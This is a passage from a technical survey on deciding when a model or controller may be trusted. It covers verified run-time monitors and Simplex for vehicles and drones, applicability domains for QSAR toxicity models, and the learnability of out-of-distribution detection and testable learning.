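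A *prediction monitor* also runs before the command takes effect, but it allows for physics that differs from the model by up to a stated amount. If the command passes and the deviation stays within that amount, the invariant holds in every state the machine can reach before the next cycle. The designers have to supply this bound, because without one the machine might do anything between two readings and no monitor could guarantee safety.

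In a simulation of the tank, the controller ran every 2 seconds and was designed to choose too large an inflow. The controller monitor caught this at 4 seconds, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a small extra inflow disturbed the level. The controller monitor raised no alarm because the commands were acceptable, but the model monitor detected at 14 seconds that the level didn't match the model. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

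A correct formula must also be turned into a correct program. Rounding can change the result of a comparison, so Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the formula on intervals guaranteed to contain the true values. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to the executable program in *VeriPhy* and tested the result on robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check during operation.

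### Braking on a wet road

Suppose engineers have proved a car safe assuming its brakes always slow it by at least 5 m/s². A car travelling at speed *v* with deceleration *b* stops within *v*²/(2*b*), so at 20 m/s it needs 40 m. The controller may therefore brake as late as 40 m from a stationary obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop.

For this assumption, the model monitor's condition on speed is *v* − *v*⁺ ≥ 5*t*⁺. After 0.1 seconds of braking, speed should have fallen by at least 0.5 m/s. On the wet road it has fallen by only 0.25 m/s, so the monitor reports that the model no longer fits.

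| | Dry road, 5 m/s² | Wet road, 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle when braking starts | 40 m | 40 m |
| Speed after 0.1 s | 19.5 m/s | 19.75 m/s |
| Distance left after 0.1 s | 38.0 m | 38.0 m |
| Distance needed to stop from there | 38.0 m | 78.0 m |

The alarm is correct and almost immediate, but the car already has 40 m less than it needs to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the car is doing anyway, so the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

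Even a faster version of this monitor could detect that the assumption about hard braking is false only when the car brakes hard. At a steady 20 m/s, the car moves the same way on both surfaces, and its motion fits the model. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² also fits, because both surfaces provide enough grip for it.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove two theorems about recovery, one for bad commands and one for departures from the physical model. The system can recover from a bad command because the fallback replaces it before it takes effect. It can recover from a departure from the physical model if the fallback steps in as the departure starts, but the monitor detects the departure only through its physical effects.

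A prediction monitor could prevent the crash if the designers had allowed for deceleration as low as 2.5 m/s². With a check every 0.1 seconds, it would trigger braking at about 82 m, which is the 80 m stopping distance plus the 2 m the car travels between checks. The car would then brake about 40 m earlier than necessary on every dry road. The allowance would still not cover ice that permits only 1 m/s², where the car would need 200 m to stop.

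Researchers have verified a more realistic version of this example. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, formalised Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye uses as a basis for its self-driving cars. For one car following another, the rules require a gap of at least

*v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, *a* is the strongest acceleration, *b* is the weakest braking the rear car will apply, and *B* is the front car's hardest braking. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap is 49.4 m. If worn tyres reduce *b* to 2.5 m/s², the gap grows to 102.3 m.

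Strauss and Mitsch proved that cars that keep this gap and follow the rules do not collide. They also proved that any shorter gap allows a collision in the worst case, so the gap leaves no margin for a car that brakes less hard than the proof assumes. They left out tyre friction because it would have made the equations of motion much harder to reason about.

In one ModelPlex simulation, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would have avoided the collision. The alarm came in time because the fault was in the controller's decision and the brakes still worked as modeled. The monitor printed in the paper checks the gap and the chosen accelerations, so if it receives only commands, it would accept a command to brake at 5 m/s² even on ice, where the car might not be able to brake that hard.

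### Monitoring a written domain on drones

The German Aerospace Center has applied run-time monitors to an operational design domain rather than to a proof. Its example is an air taxi that uses a camera and a neural network to look for people on a landing pad.

*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, describes how to turn the written domain into a monitor. Engineers enter the limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A program then translates each limit into RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. For instance, an altitude range of 20 to 50 m becomes two triggers, one for readings below the range and one for readings above it. Further triggers can warn the operator at 25 and 45 m, before the drone leaves the range.

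Someone still has to match each condition in the domain by hand to a field in the flight data, which may use a different unit or reference point. The domain gives altitude in metres above the ground, whereas the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level. In the published example, the limits of 20 and 50 m became 200 and 230 m, apparently because the ground is 180 m above sea level. A mistake in this step could invalidate the test. At an airfield 30 m above sea level, a drone flying 10 m above the ground would log 40 m, and a monitor without the correction would accept it even though the drone is below the 20 m limit.

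Torens and colleagues ran the monitor on logs from real drone flights, where it flagged a breach of the altitude limit. They also tested it in a flight simulator, where a script deliberately pushed a Boeing 737 outside its limits. These tests showed that the translation works, but this is a modest result because the limits are simple comparisons. Conditions such as cloudiness or "urban environment" are harder to check because no single sensor measures them. Torens and colleagues conclude that an aircraft can't safely use the neural network if it can't determine a condition at all.

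In a separate flight campaign, described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the limits matter. They flew a six-rotor drone over mannequins at an airfield. They set narrower limits for the person detector than for the aircraft, based on the available training images and engineering judgement, and then deliberately broke those narrower limits.

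| Condition | Aircraft's limits | Person detector's limits | Values flown outside the detector's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | 45° forward and backward |

The monitor also checked the drone's position against four overlapping virtual fences, to keep it over the kind of ground it was meant to observe. Twelve flights produced 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random 587 by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the detector's reports were correct (its precision), and it found 51% of the mannequins (its recall). For images taken within the detector's limits, precision rose to 96% and recall to 87%.

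The limits clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, but most of the values outside them were extreme, so we can't tell much from the comparison about a flight at 52 m. Even inside the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. For a landing air taxi, missing a person is the dangerous error, because a false detection usually causes only an aborted landing.

On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing down, all within the limits in the table. A second monitor, meant for such cases, compares the brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges in each image with fixed limits and with the training images. The first three measures hardly changed under the tape. The edge score never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so a threshold between the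 two would have caught every blurred image. This is a strong result, but it covers only one kind of blur at one airfield, and a different fault might leave the edges intact.

When either monitor found a problem, the system marked the detector's output as untrustworthy and left the decision to the pilot, who could still see the camera image. The researchers had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

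### The Simplex arrangement

Connecting them would produce a version of Simplex, an arrangement that control engineers introduced in the 1990s. A Simplex system has a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The capable controller normally runs the machine. The monitor switches to the simpler one before the machine reaches a state from which the simpler controller could no longer keep it safe.

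*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with Simplex monitors. Both do the same job, but a theorem prover derives ModelPlex monitors from the verified model. They check the physics as well as the controller, whereas a traditional Simplex system assumes that the machine obeys its model.

Unlike the identical backup on Ariane 5, a simpler controller is unlikely to share a programming error with the one it replaces, but it still depends on the same brakes, tyres and road. In the wet-road example, handing over at 40 m does not help, because the backup's proof also assumes braking at 5 m/s².

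Switching back is also a design problem. A machine that stays near a limit may switch repeatedly between the two controllers, and one that often leaves its range can seldom use the capable controller. Torens and colleagues discuss both problems for aircraft and recommend degrading the function gradually instead of dropping it at once.

Simplex remains the standard proposal for newer systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) puts it at the base of its plan for vehicles and robots that use language models and similar networks. Engineers would set the monitor's thresholds from testing and derive its safety constraints from verification. The paper is a research agenda and has no trial results.

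### When sensors leave the state uncertain

The monitors described so far treat sensor readings as the true values. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper covers sensors that may be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. The monitor then checks whether any possible true values within Δ of the readings would fit the model.

In their example, one aircraft measures the constant speed of another with an error of at most 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. Suppose three successive readings are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.75. Neighbouring readings differ by 0.12 and 0.13, so each pair is within the limit. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second narrows this to between 0.52 and 0.60. The third puts it at 0.65 or higher, so no constant speed is consistent with all three.

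A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a gradual drift. Mitsch and Platzer fix this with a rolling estimate, which carries the narrowed range of possible true values forward instead of starting afresh with each reading. They prove that the invariant holds as long as the readings pass the monitor's checks, provided that the controller allows for every value in that range and the sensor's error never exceeds Δ. The guarantee therefore does not cover a broken sensor whose error exceeds Δ.

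Uncertainty causes a different problem when the controller can try again. Many newer systems use a learned policy or a language model to propose actions, and a monitor tests each proposal before the machine carries it out. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that a common way of certifying such a monitor fails. Engineers make sure that the test wrongly accepts any given unsafe action with a probability of at most α, say 5%. But a planner that receives a rejection usually proposes something else. If it proposes *k* unsafe actions and the test's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through is

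1 − (1 − α)^*k*

With α limiting the error probability to 5% for each action, the system's probability of at least one error is 40% over 10 attempts and 92% over 50 if errors are independent, even when the planner is not trying to defeat the monitor. For 10 attempts, the probability could range from 5% if the errors always coincided to 50% if they never did.

The fix is to certify a whole set of actions at once. The monitor works out which actions it will permit, and the 5% limit applies to the probability that this set contains any unsafe action, so repeated attempts can't raise the risk above that limit. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to limit the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal for every planner.

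The monitor keeps a region of states consistent with the readings and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. If this calculation involves no randomness, the probability of a safety violation during the whole run is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the region and η is the risk left over from the original safety case, including the fallback. Engineers can then replace the planner without repeating the safety argument.

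The region has to contain all the uncertain quantities at once. If thirteen quantities each had a separate 95% interval with independent errors, all thirteen intervals would be right only 51% of the time. The planner must also have no way to reach the controls except through the monitor, and the monitor must apply its check even when the planner reports high confidence. Wan and colleagues don't specify how engineers determine which actions are safe in a given state. If engineers use a model of the machine, they still need something like ModelPlex to check that the model fits the machine.

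Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let ᾱ be the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action in the second state, and β the probability that the monitor refuses the action in the first. Let δ measure how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

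ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The wet road fits this description. Driving on at 20 m/s until an obstacle is 40 m away is safe on a dry road and unsafe on a wet one, but the car's readings before it brakes are nearly the same on both. If δ is 0.1 and the designers accept a 5% risk of permitting this on a wet road, the monitor must refuse it on a dry road at least 85% of the time. To avoid so many false rejections, the designers can exclude wet roads from the operating limits, but the car then needs another way to recognise a wet road. They can also have the car brake early enough for both surfaces, or fit a sensor that measures the road. A sensor that raised δ to 0.9 would lower the minimum false rejection rate to 5%.

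## Toxicity prediction: deciding which chemicals a model may be used on

Chemists can predict the toxicity of an untested chemical from its structure, using a formula or program fitted to chemicals that laboratories have already tested. Such a model is called a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR). Its guarantee is an error rate measured on chemicals with known results, and that rate applies to a new chemical only if the chemical is similar enough to the tested ones. Chemists call the covered range the model's applicability domain. They can rarely define it as exactly as car designers can specify the braking their safety proof requires.

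### What the OECD asks for

The conditions regulators use come from the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004). OECD member countries agreed that a model for regulatory use should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of its accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. According to the UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, the European Chemicals Agency recommends these principles for predictions under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

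In later guidance, the OECD (2007) defined the domain as the chemical structures and responses for which a model predicts "with a given reliability". The boundary therefore depends on how much error the user can tolerate. The guidance gives the example of a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight, based on measurements for ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are outside it because methanol is lighter than any of the measured alcohols and octanol is heavier.

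Regulators learned from experience that a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has assessors check each prediction as well as the model. They check whether the input was correct, whether the substance is inside the model's domain, and whether the prediction is reliable and answers the regulatory question.

To check the domain, the assessor compares the substance with the developer's definition of the domain and any list of known limitations. If the substance is clearly outside, the assessor normally drops the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as when no experiment is possible. If the substance is near the boundary, the decision depends on the reliability check. For this check, the assessor looks at how well the model predicts similar chemicals with measured results and whether the body might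 turn the substance into something more toxic. The assessor rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high and gives more weight to critical items. The OECD set no numerical thresholds because scientists don't agree on them and because screening a database requires less certainty than judging one substance.

Many published models have no explicitly defined domain to check a chemical against. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025), which covers chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, counted 32 such models, about 37% of the total.

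### Ranges, neighbours and fragments

Most membership tests use descriptors, which are numbers computed from a chemical's structure. One common descriptor, log Kow, measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water.

The simplest test accepts a chemical if each of its descriptors lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set. This can let in chemicals with combinations of values that don't appear in the training set. For example, if the training set contains only small water-soluble molecules and large fat-soluble ones, a small fat-soluble molecule passes because its size and solubility are each within range.

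A nearest-neighbour test measures how similar the new chemical is to its closest matches in the training data, often the closest five. Chemists usually measure similarity with the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If two molecules have 20 features between them and share 12, they score 0.6.

A fragment test cuts the molecule into pieces and raises a warning if any piece is absent from the training set. The test matters most for models that look for toxic fragments. Such a model may predict "not toxic" only because it never learned what one of the molecule's fragments does.

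### The leverage test

Leverage measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training set. For a model with one descriptor *x* and *n* training chemicals, it is

*h* = 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is the training average and the sum runs over the training chemicals. The usual cut-off is 3*p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of descriptors plus one. This is three times the average leverage in the training set.

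For 30 training chemicals with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is 3 × 2/30 = 0.2, and the sum in the formula is 29. A chemical 2 standard deviations from the average has a leverage of 1/30 + 4/29 = 0.17, so the test accepts it. At 2.5 standard deviations the leverage is 1/30 + 6.25/29 = 0.25, and the test rejects it. The boundary lies at about 2.2 standard deviations, and it stays there for larger training sets because the leverage and the cut-off shrink together.

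The OECD's 2007 guidance applies the test to a real model that uses log Kow to predict the concentration that kills half of a group of fathead minnows. With 86 training chemicals, the cut-off is 0.07. Two of eight new chemicals exceeded it, as did six of the training chemicals.

For a straight-line model, the variance of a prediction's error is σ²(1 + *h*), where *h* is the leverage and σ² is the variance of the scatter around the line. Moving from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations therefore increases the typical error by only about 3% if the straight line continues. The reason for rejecting the second chemical is that the line may not continue. In aldehydes, for example, toxicity follows log Kow until the molecule has more than ten carbon atoms, when the mechanism changes and the relation no longer holds. Leverage can't show where such a change happens, so the cut-off is a convention.

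### Errors inside and outside the domain

Four models published in 2026 can be compared. *ERβ-Score* predicts which compounds act on an oestrogen receptor, *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* concerns how well compounds enter the brain, and *Odor-Sight* predicts which ones have a smell. Only *ToxLens* (Strømme, de Sá and Ascher, 2026) predicts toxicity itself, on 11 endpoints. The paper compares the quarter of molecules nearest to the training data with the farthest quarter.

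| Model | Measure | Inside or nearest | Outside or farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ERβ-Score* | AUROC | 0.87 (316 compounds) | 0.41 (23 compounds) |
| Blood–brain barrier | Typical error, log units | 0.435 (199 compounds) | 0.960 (13 compounds) |
| *Odor-Sight* | Wrong predictions | 9.2% (35 of 380) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |
| *ToxLens* | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.77 |

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5.

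All four models did worse on unfamiliar compounds, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The blood–brain barrier study classed 4 of its 13 "outside" compounds as outside because the model's error on them was large, so part of the difference comes from how the group was defined. An operator couldn't apply that rule to an untested compound, because the model's error on it is unknown.

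For *Odor-Sight*, the gap could easily be chance, since only six of the 41 errors were outside the domain. Rejecting every compound outside the domain would have lowered the error rate only from 9.8% to 9.2%. For *ToxLens*, an AUROC of 0.77 is far better than guessing, so rejecting the whole farthest quarter would discard many useful predictions.

### Why tests disagree about the same chemical

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) compares several tests on the same model and 108 chemicals. The model uses five descriptors to predict bioconcentration, the build-up of a chemical in living things. The last column shows how much larger the model's typical error was for rejected chemicals than for accepted ones.

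| Membership test | Rejected, of 108 | Extra error, log units |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each descriptor | 2 | 1.80 |
| Distance to the centre (closely related to leverage) | 5 | 0.16 |
| Distance to the five nearest neighbours | 13 | 1.34 |
| Smallest convex region around the training set | 31 | 0.37 |
| Density of training chemicals nearby | 46 | 0.37 |

The tests give different results because they define "outside" differently. A range test accepts everything in a box, including its empty corners, whereas a density test also rejects chemicals in gaps between the training chemicals. The range test's 1.80 depends on only two chemicals. On a second bioconcentration model, the range test rejected one chemical and the extra error was 0.04.

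Some rejections were wrong. Five of the methods rejected one chemical that the model had predicted well. On another set of 95 chemicals, prediction errors were smaller for the chemicals that the distance-to-centre test rejected than for those it accepted.

The similarity cut-off also affects how many molecules fall inside a model's domain. The *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) applies a similarity test to 18,992 computer-generated molecules. Raising the required similarity from 0.2465 to 0.40 reduces the share inside the domain from 93.0% to 55.7%.

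When tests disagree about whether a model may be used on a chemical, the result depends on the rule for combining them. *GenoITS*, a tool for predicting genetic damage, accepts a compound if any one of four tests accepts it. The OECD's 2007 guidance describes a stricter procedure in which a chemical must pass four stages, covering its physical properties, structure, mechanism and metabolism. Suppose that each of four tests wrongly accepts 20% of unsuitable chemicals and wrongly rejects 10% of suitable ones, and that their errors are independent. A rule that requires only one pass would accept 59% of unsuitable chemicals and reject almost no suitable ones, while a rule that requires all four would accept 0.2% of unsuitable chemicals and reject 34% of suitable ones. Real tests often share descriptors, so their errors overlap and the difference between the rules would be smaller.

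### Activity cliffs

A model can be wrong about a chemical that is well inside its domain. Ukaegbu, Kopańska and colleagues built models that predict whether a chemical causes skin allergy (*Optimizing skin sensitization prediction across activity cliffs*, 2026). Their domain test accepted all 235 test chemicals, but the best model was right on only 81% of them and wrong on about 45.

The test was very lenient. It compared a chemical's average similarity to its five closest training chemicals with a cut-off of 0.153, only slightly above the average similarity of two randomly chosen training chemicals. With 939 training chemicals, almost any chemical has five whose similarity to it is above that cut-off.

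A stricter cut-off would not remove the errors at activity cliffs, which are pairs of similar molecules with very different effects. In an example from *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* (2023), adding one hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) makes a compound almost a thousand times better at blocking a blood-clotting protein. In the skin data, butyl methacrylate causes allergy but dodecyl methacrylate, which has a longer carbon chain, does not.

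Descriptor tests miss cliffs because they measure only a chemical's position, and the two chemicals in a pair lie close together. Fragment tests can miss them too. The OECD's 2007 guidance describes some esters, a common class of organic compounds, that are only mildly toxic to fish. Adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a plain carbon chain doesn't change how a chemical acts. But a halogen on the carbon next to an ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule react with large biological molecules, which sharply increases its toxicity. If the training set contains halogens and esters only in separate chemicals, a test that uses small fragments won't flag the combination. Larger fragments would reveal it, but they would also cause many more false rejections.

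A model can learn a cliff, where similar chemicals differ sharply in toxicity, if the training data contain enough examples. Ukaegbu and colleagues' random forest, which combines many decision trees, correctly classified dodecyl methacrylate as a non-allergen and three similar chemicals as allergens. Their nearest-neighbour model wrongly classified dodecyl methacrylate as an allergen, like its neighbours.

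### Using the model's estimated error

Some researchers argue that similarity is only a stand-in for the likely size of the prediction error, which is what the operator wants to know. They estimate the error directly, for example by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. This can also flag a chemical that resembles the training data, and so passes a distance test, but lies close to the line between "toxic" and "not toxic".

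Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared both kinds of measure and found that those using the model's own uncertainty worked better. The best measure came from a neural network that represents its weights as probability distributions. However, their five datasets covered subjects such as house prices and wine quality, not toxicity.

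*Methodological Challenges in the Application of QSAR Models for Chemical Prioritization* (2026) describes a model for pollutants that act on the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, a protein involved in toxic responses. The model was 90% accurate on predictions classed as reliable based on its own probabilities, and 72.5% accurate on all predictions. These figures imply that at least 19% of the chemicals were classed as unreliable, and more if any of the predictions for those chemicals were correct.

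Error estimates also get worse far from the training data. In *ToxLens*, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.08 for the quarter of molecules nearest the training data and 0.13 for the farthest quarter. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found the same pattern in materials. Learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs have theoretical limits of their own, and their performance also depends on which part of the network they use. In *Odor-Sight*, a novelty score from a middle layer was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones 74% of the time, compared with 51% for a score from the final layer, which is about the same as guessing.

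Estimated error therefore seems better for ranking chemicals near the training data, but distance from that data is still needed to decide where the estimates stop being trustworthy. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) combines the two, using the density of nearby training data to predict where errors become too large and where the error estimates become unreliable.

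Neither approach detects a sharp change in toxicity that is missing from the training data. Several models trained on the same mildly toxic esters will probably agree that a new ester is mild, so the estimated error will be low even if a halogen next to the carbonyl group makes it dangerous. Assessors can look for known reactive groups and compare measured results for the most similar chemicals, as in the OECD's reliability check. If those chemicals differ sharply in toxicity, a laboratory test is safer than relying on the prediction.

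## Testable learning: accepting or refusing a new data distribution

Chemists choose the descriptors they use to compare molecules, but a neural network that classifies images or text learns its own during training. An out-of-distribution detector uses these learned descriptors to score how unfamiliar an input looks. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the input as outside the covered range. Researchers usually build the detector from the classifier and give it only familiar data, because they don't know what unfamiliar data will look like.

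### Confidence and distance scores

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. For an input *x*, the network gives each class *i* a probability *p*ᵢ(*x*), and the score is the largest of these, known as the maximum softmax probability:

confidence(*x*) = maxᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*)

A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would accept a photograph that a cat–dog classifier labels "dog" with probability 0.98 and reject one labeled "dog" with probability 0.55.

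Distance scores use the network's features, which are the numbers it computes just before it assigns probabilities. Engineers record the average features *μ*ᵢ of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around those averages. For a new input with features *e*(*x*), the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

*M*(*x*) = minᵢ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ)

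With a single feature, this score is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average, so an input three standard deviations away scores 9. In chemistry, leverage measures nearly the same thing for hand-picked descriptors.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can look familiar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither confidence scores nor feature-distance scores measure what the operator wants to know. Confidence reflects how clearly one known class fits better than the others, and distance reflects how unusual the features are. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn features that separate both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane has a feature that the network uses to identify dogs, the network may label it "dog" with high confidence.

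In one experiment, a network learned to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and was then tested on images of dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. The distance score ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image of the trained classes only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A network's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input resembles its training data. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects, so a network trained on it is unsure of the label even though the photograph is ordinary. Networks also often label unfamiliar images confidently. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks, setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, scores based on the networks' outputs wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. A language model trained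 to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other collections. One of these, SNLI, uses the same task as the training data, so accepting its examples may have done little harm.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector isn't trained on the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it somewhat. They also found that most features are irrelevant to any given detection task. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others,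 so an operator can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

The usual remedies only partly help. A network trained to be unsure about a set of outliers lost more than 10% of its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images. Another network, whose extra "other" class was trained on cups and skyscrapers, recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks do better, but the largest one tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on the hardest collection.

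Another approach is to model how probable each input is and reject the improbable ones. A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows why a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. This model ranks a random familiar value as more probable than a random unfamiliar one 85.5% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, does so 92.1% of the time because it ranks smaller values as more probable.

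This criticism is strongest for inputs from new classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly. Under covariate shift, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, the inputs change but the correct output for any given input stays the same. The classifier may still work well on the new scans, in which case a detector that flags all of them would produce false rejections.

### When detection is impossible to learn

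Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that any classifier in a chosen family can achieve as the training set grows. This must hold for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration and for every share of unfamiliar inputs.

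When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, an algorithm cannot always tell from its training data whether accepting or rejecting the overlapping inputs will cause fewer errors. Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, and that a fraction α of all deployment inputs are unfamiliar. Accepting the lookalikes causes errors on 0.5α of all inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better if α is 10% (5% errors against 18%), but rejecting is better if α is 80% (4% against 40%). The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one.

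Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar data + α × lowest error on unfamiliar data

In the example, the right-hand side is zero because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar data and rejecting everything makes no errors on unfamiliar data. No single classifier does both, so the left-hand side is not zero. Fang and colleagues prove that if the unfamiliar data may be anything, detection is not learnable for any family of classifiers that can divide inputs into accepted and rejected in more than one way.

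Even when overlap is forbidden, detection is not learnable if the family of classifiers meets three conditions together: its flexibility is limited (it has a finite VC dimension, the standard measure of flexibility), every input is rejected by at least one classifier in the family, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier may accept. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition only technically, since there are about 10^7,398 possible 32 × 32 colour images.

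The positive results hold only under restrictions on the unfamiliar data. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier is nearly the best both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that may accompany them. This is plausible when unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not avoid them.

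Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several become positive results under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. An operator with a fixed training set may still not know whether it is large enough for the case at hand.

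### Accepting or refusing a whole distribution

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, set a different task. A learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. It must either refuse the new distribution altogether or accept it and output a predictor. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

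- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the predictor's error rate in deployment is at most ε plus a multiple of λ.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Here λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the chosen family achieves. It is zero if one rule labels both sets of data perfectly.

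Both conditions are necessary, because a learner could be sound by always refusing or complete by always accepting. Together they require the learner not to accept a predictor that fails on the deployment inputs, whatever those inputs are, but they don't require it to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The definition limits false rejections only when the input distribution is unchanged, so the learner may refuse even when the change is harmless.

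Comparing the two input distributions directly requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even in simple cases. Klivans and colleagues instead compare only the aspects of the distributions that could affect the predictor.

### The moment-matching test

Their main example is the halfspace, a rule that adds up *d* inputs with different weights and compares the total with a threshold τ:

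*f*(*x*) = sign(*v*·*x* − τ)

The training inputs follow a standard normal distribution in *d* dimensions, and one unknown halfspace labels both training and deployment data correctly, so λ = 0. The algorithm depends on how balanced the training labels are.

If both labels are reasonably common, the learner can estimate *v* and τ very accurately. It then counts the deployment inputs on which the halfspaces close to its estimate disagree. If there are too many such inputs, it refuses. Otherwise, it outputs its estimate.

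If nearly all the labels are the same, say −1, the learner can't determine the direction of the rare +1 region. It could answer −1 every time, but this would produce many errors if the deployment inputs were concentrated in that region. The learner therefore checks the inputs' moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as *x*₁² or *x*₁*x*₂³. It refuses if any moment up to order *k* differs noticeably from its value under the normal distribution, where *k* grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

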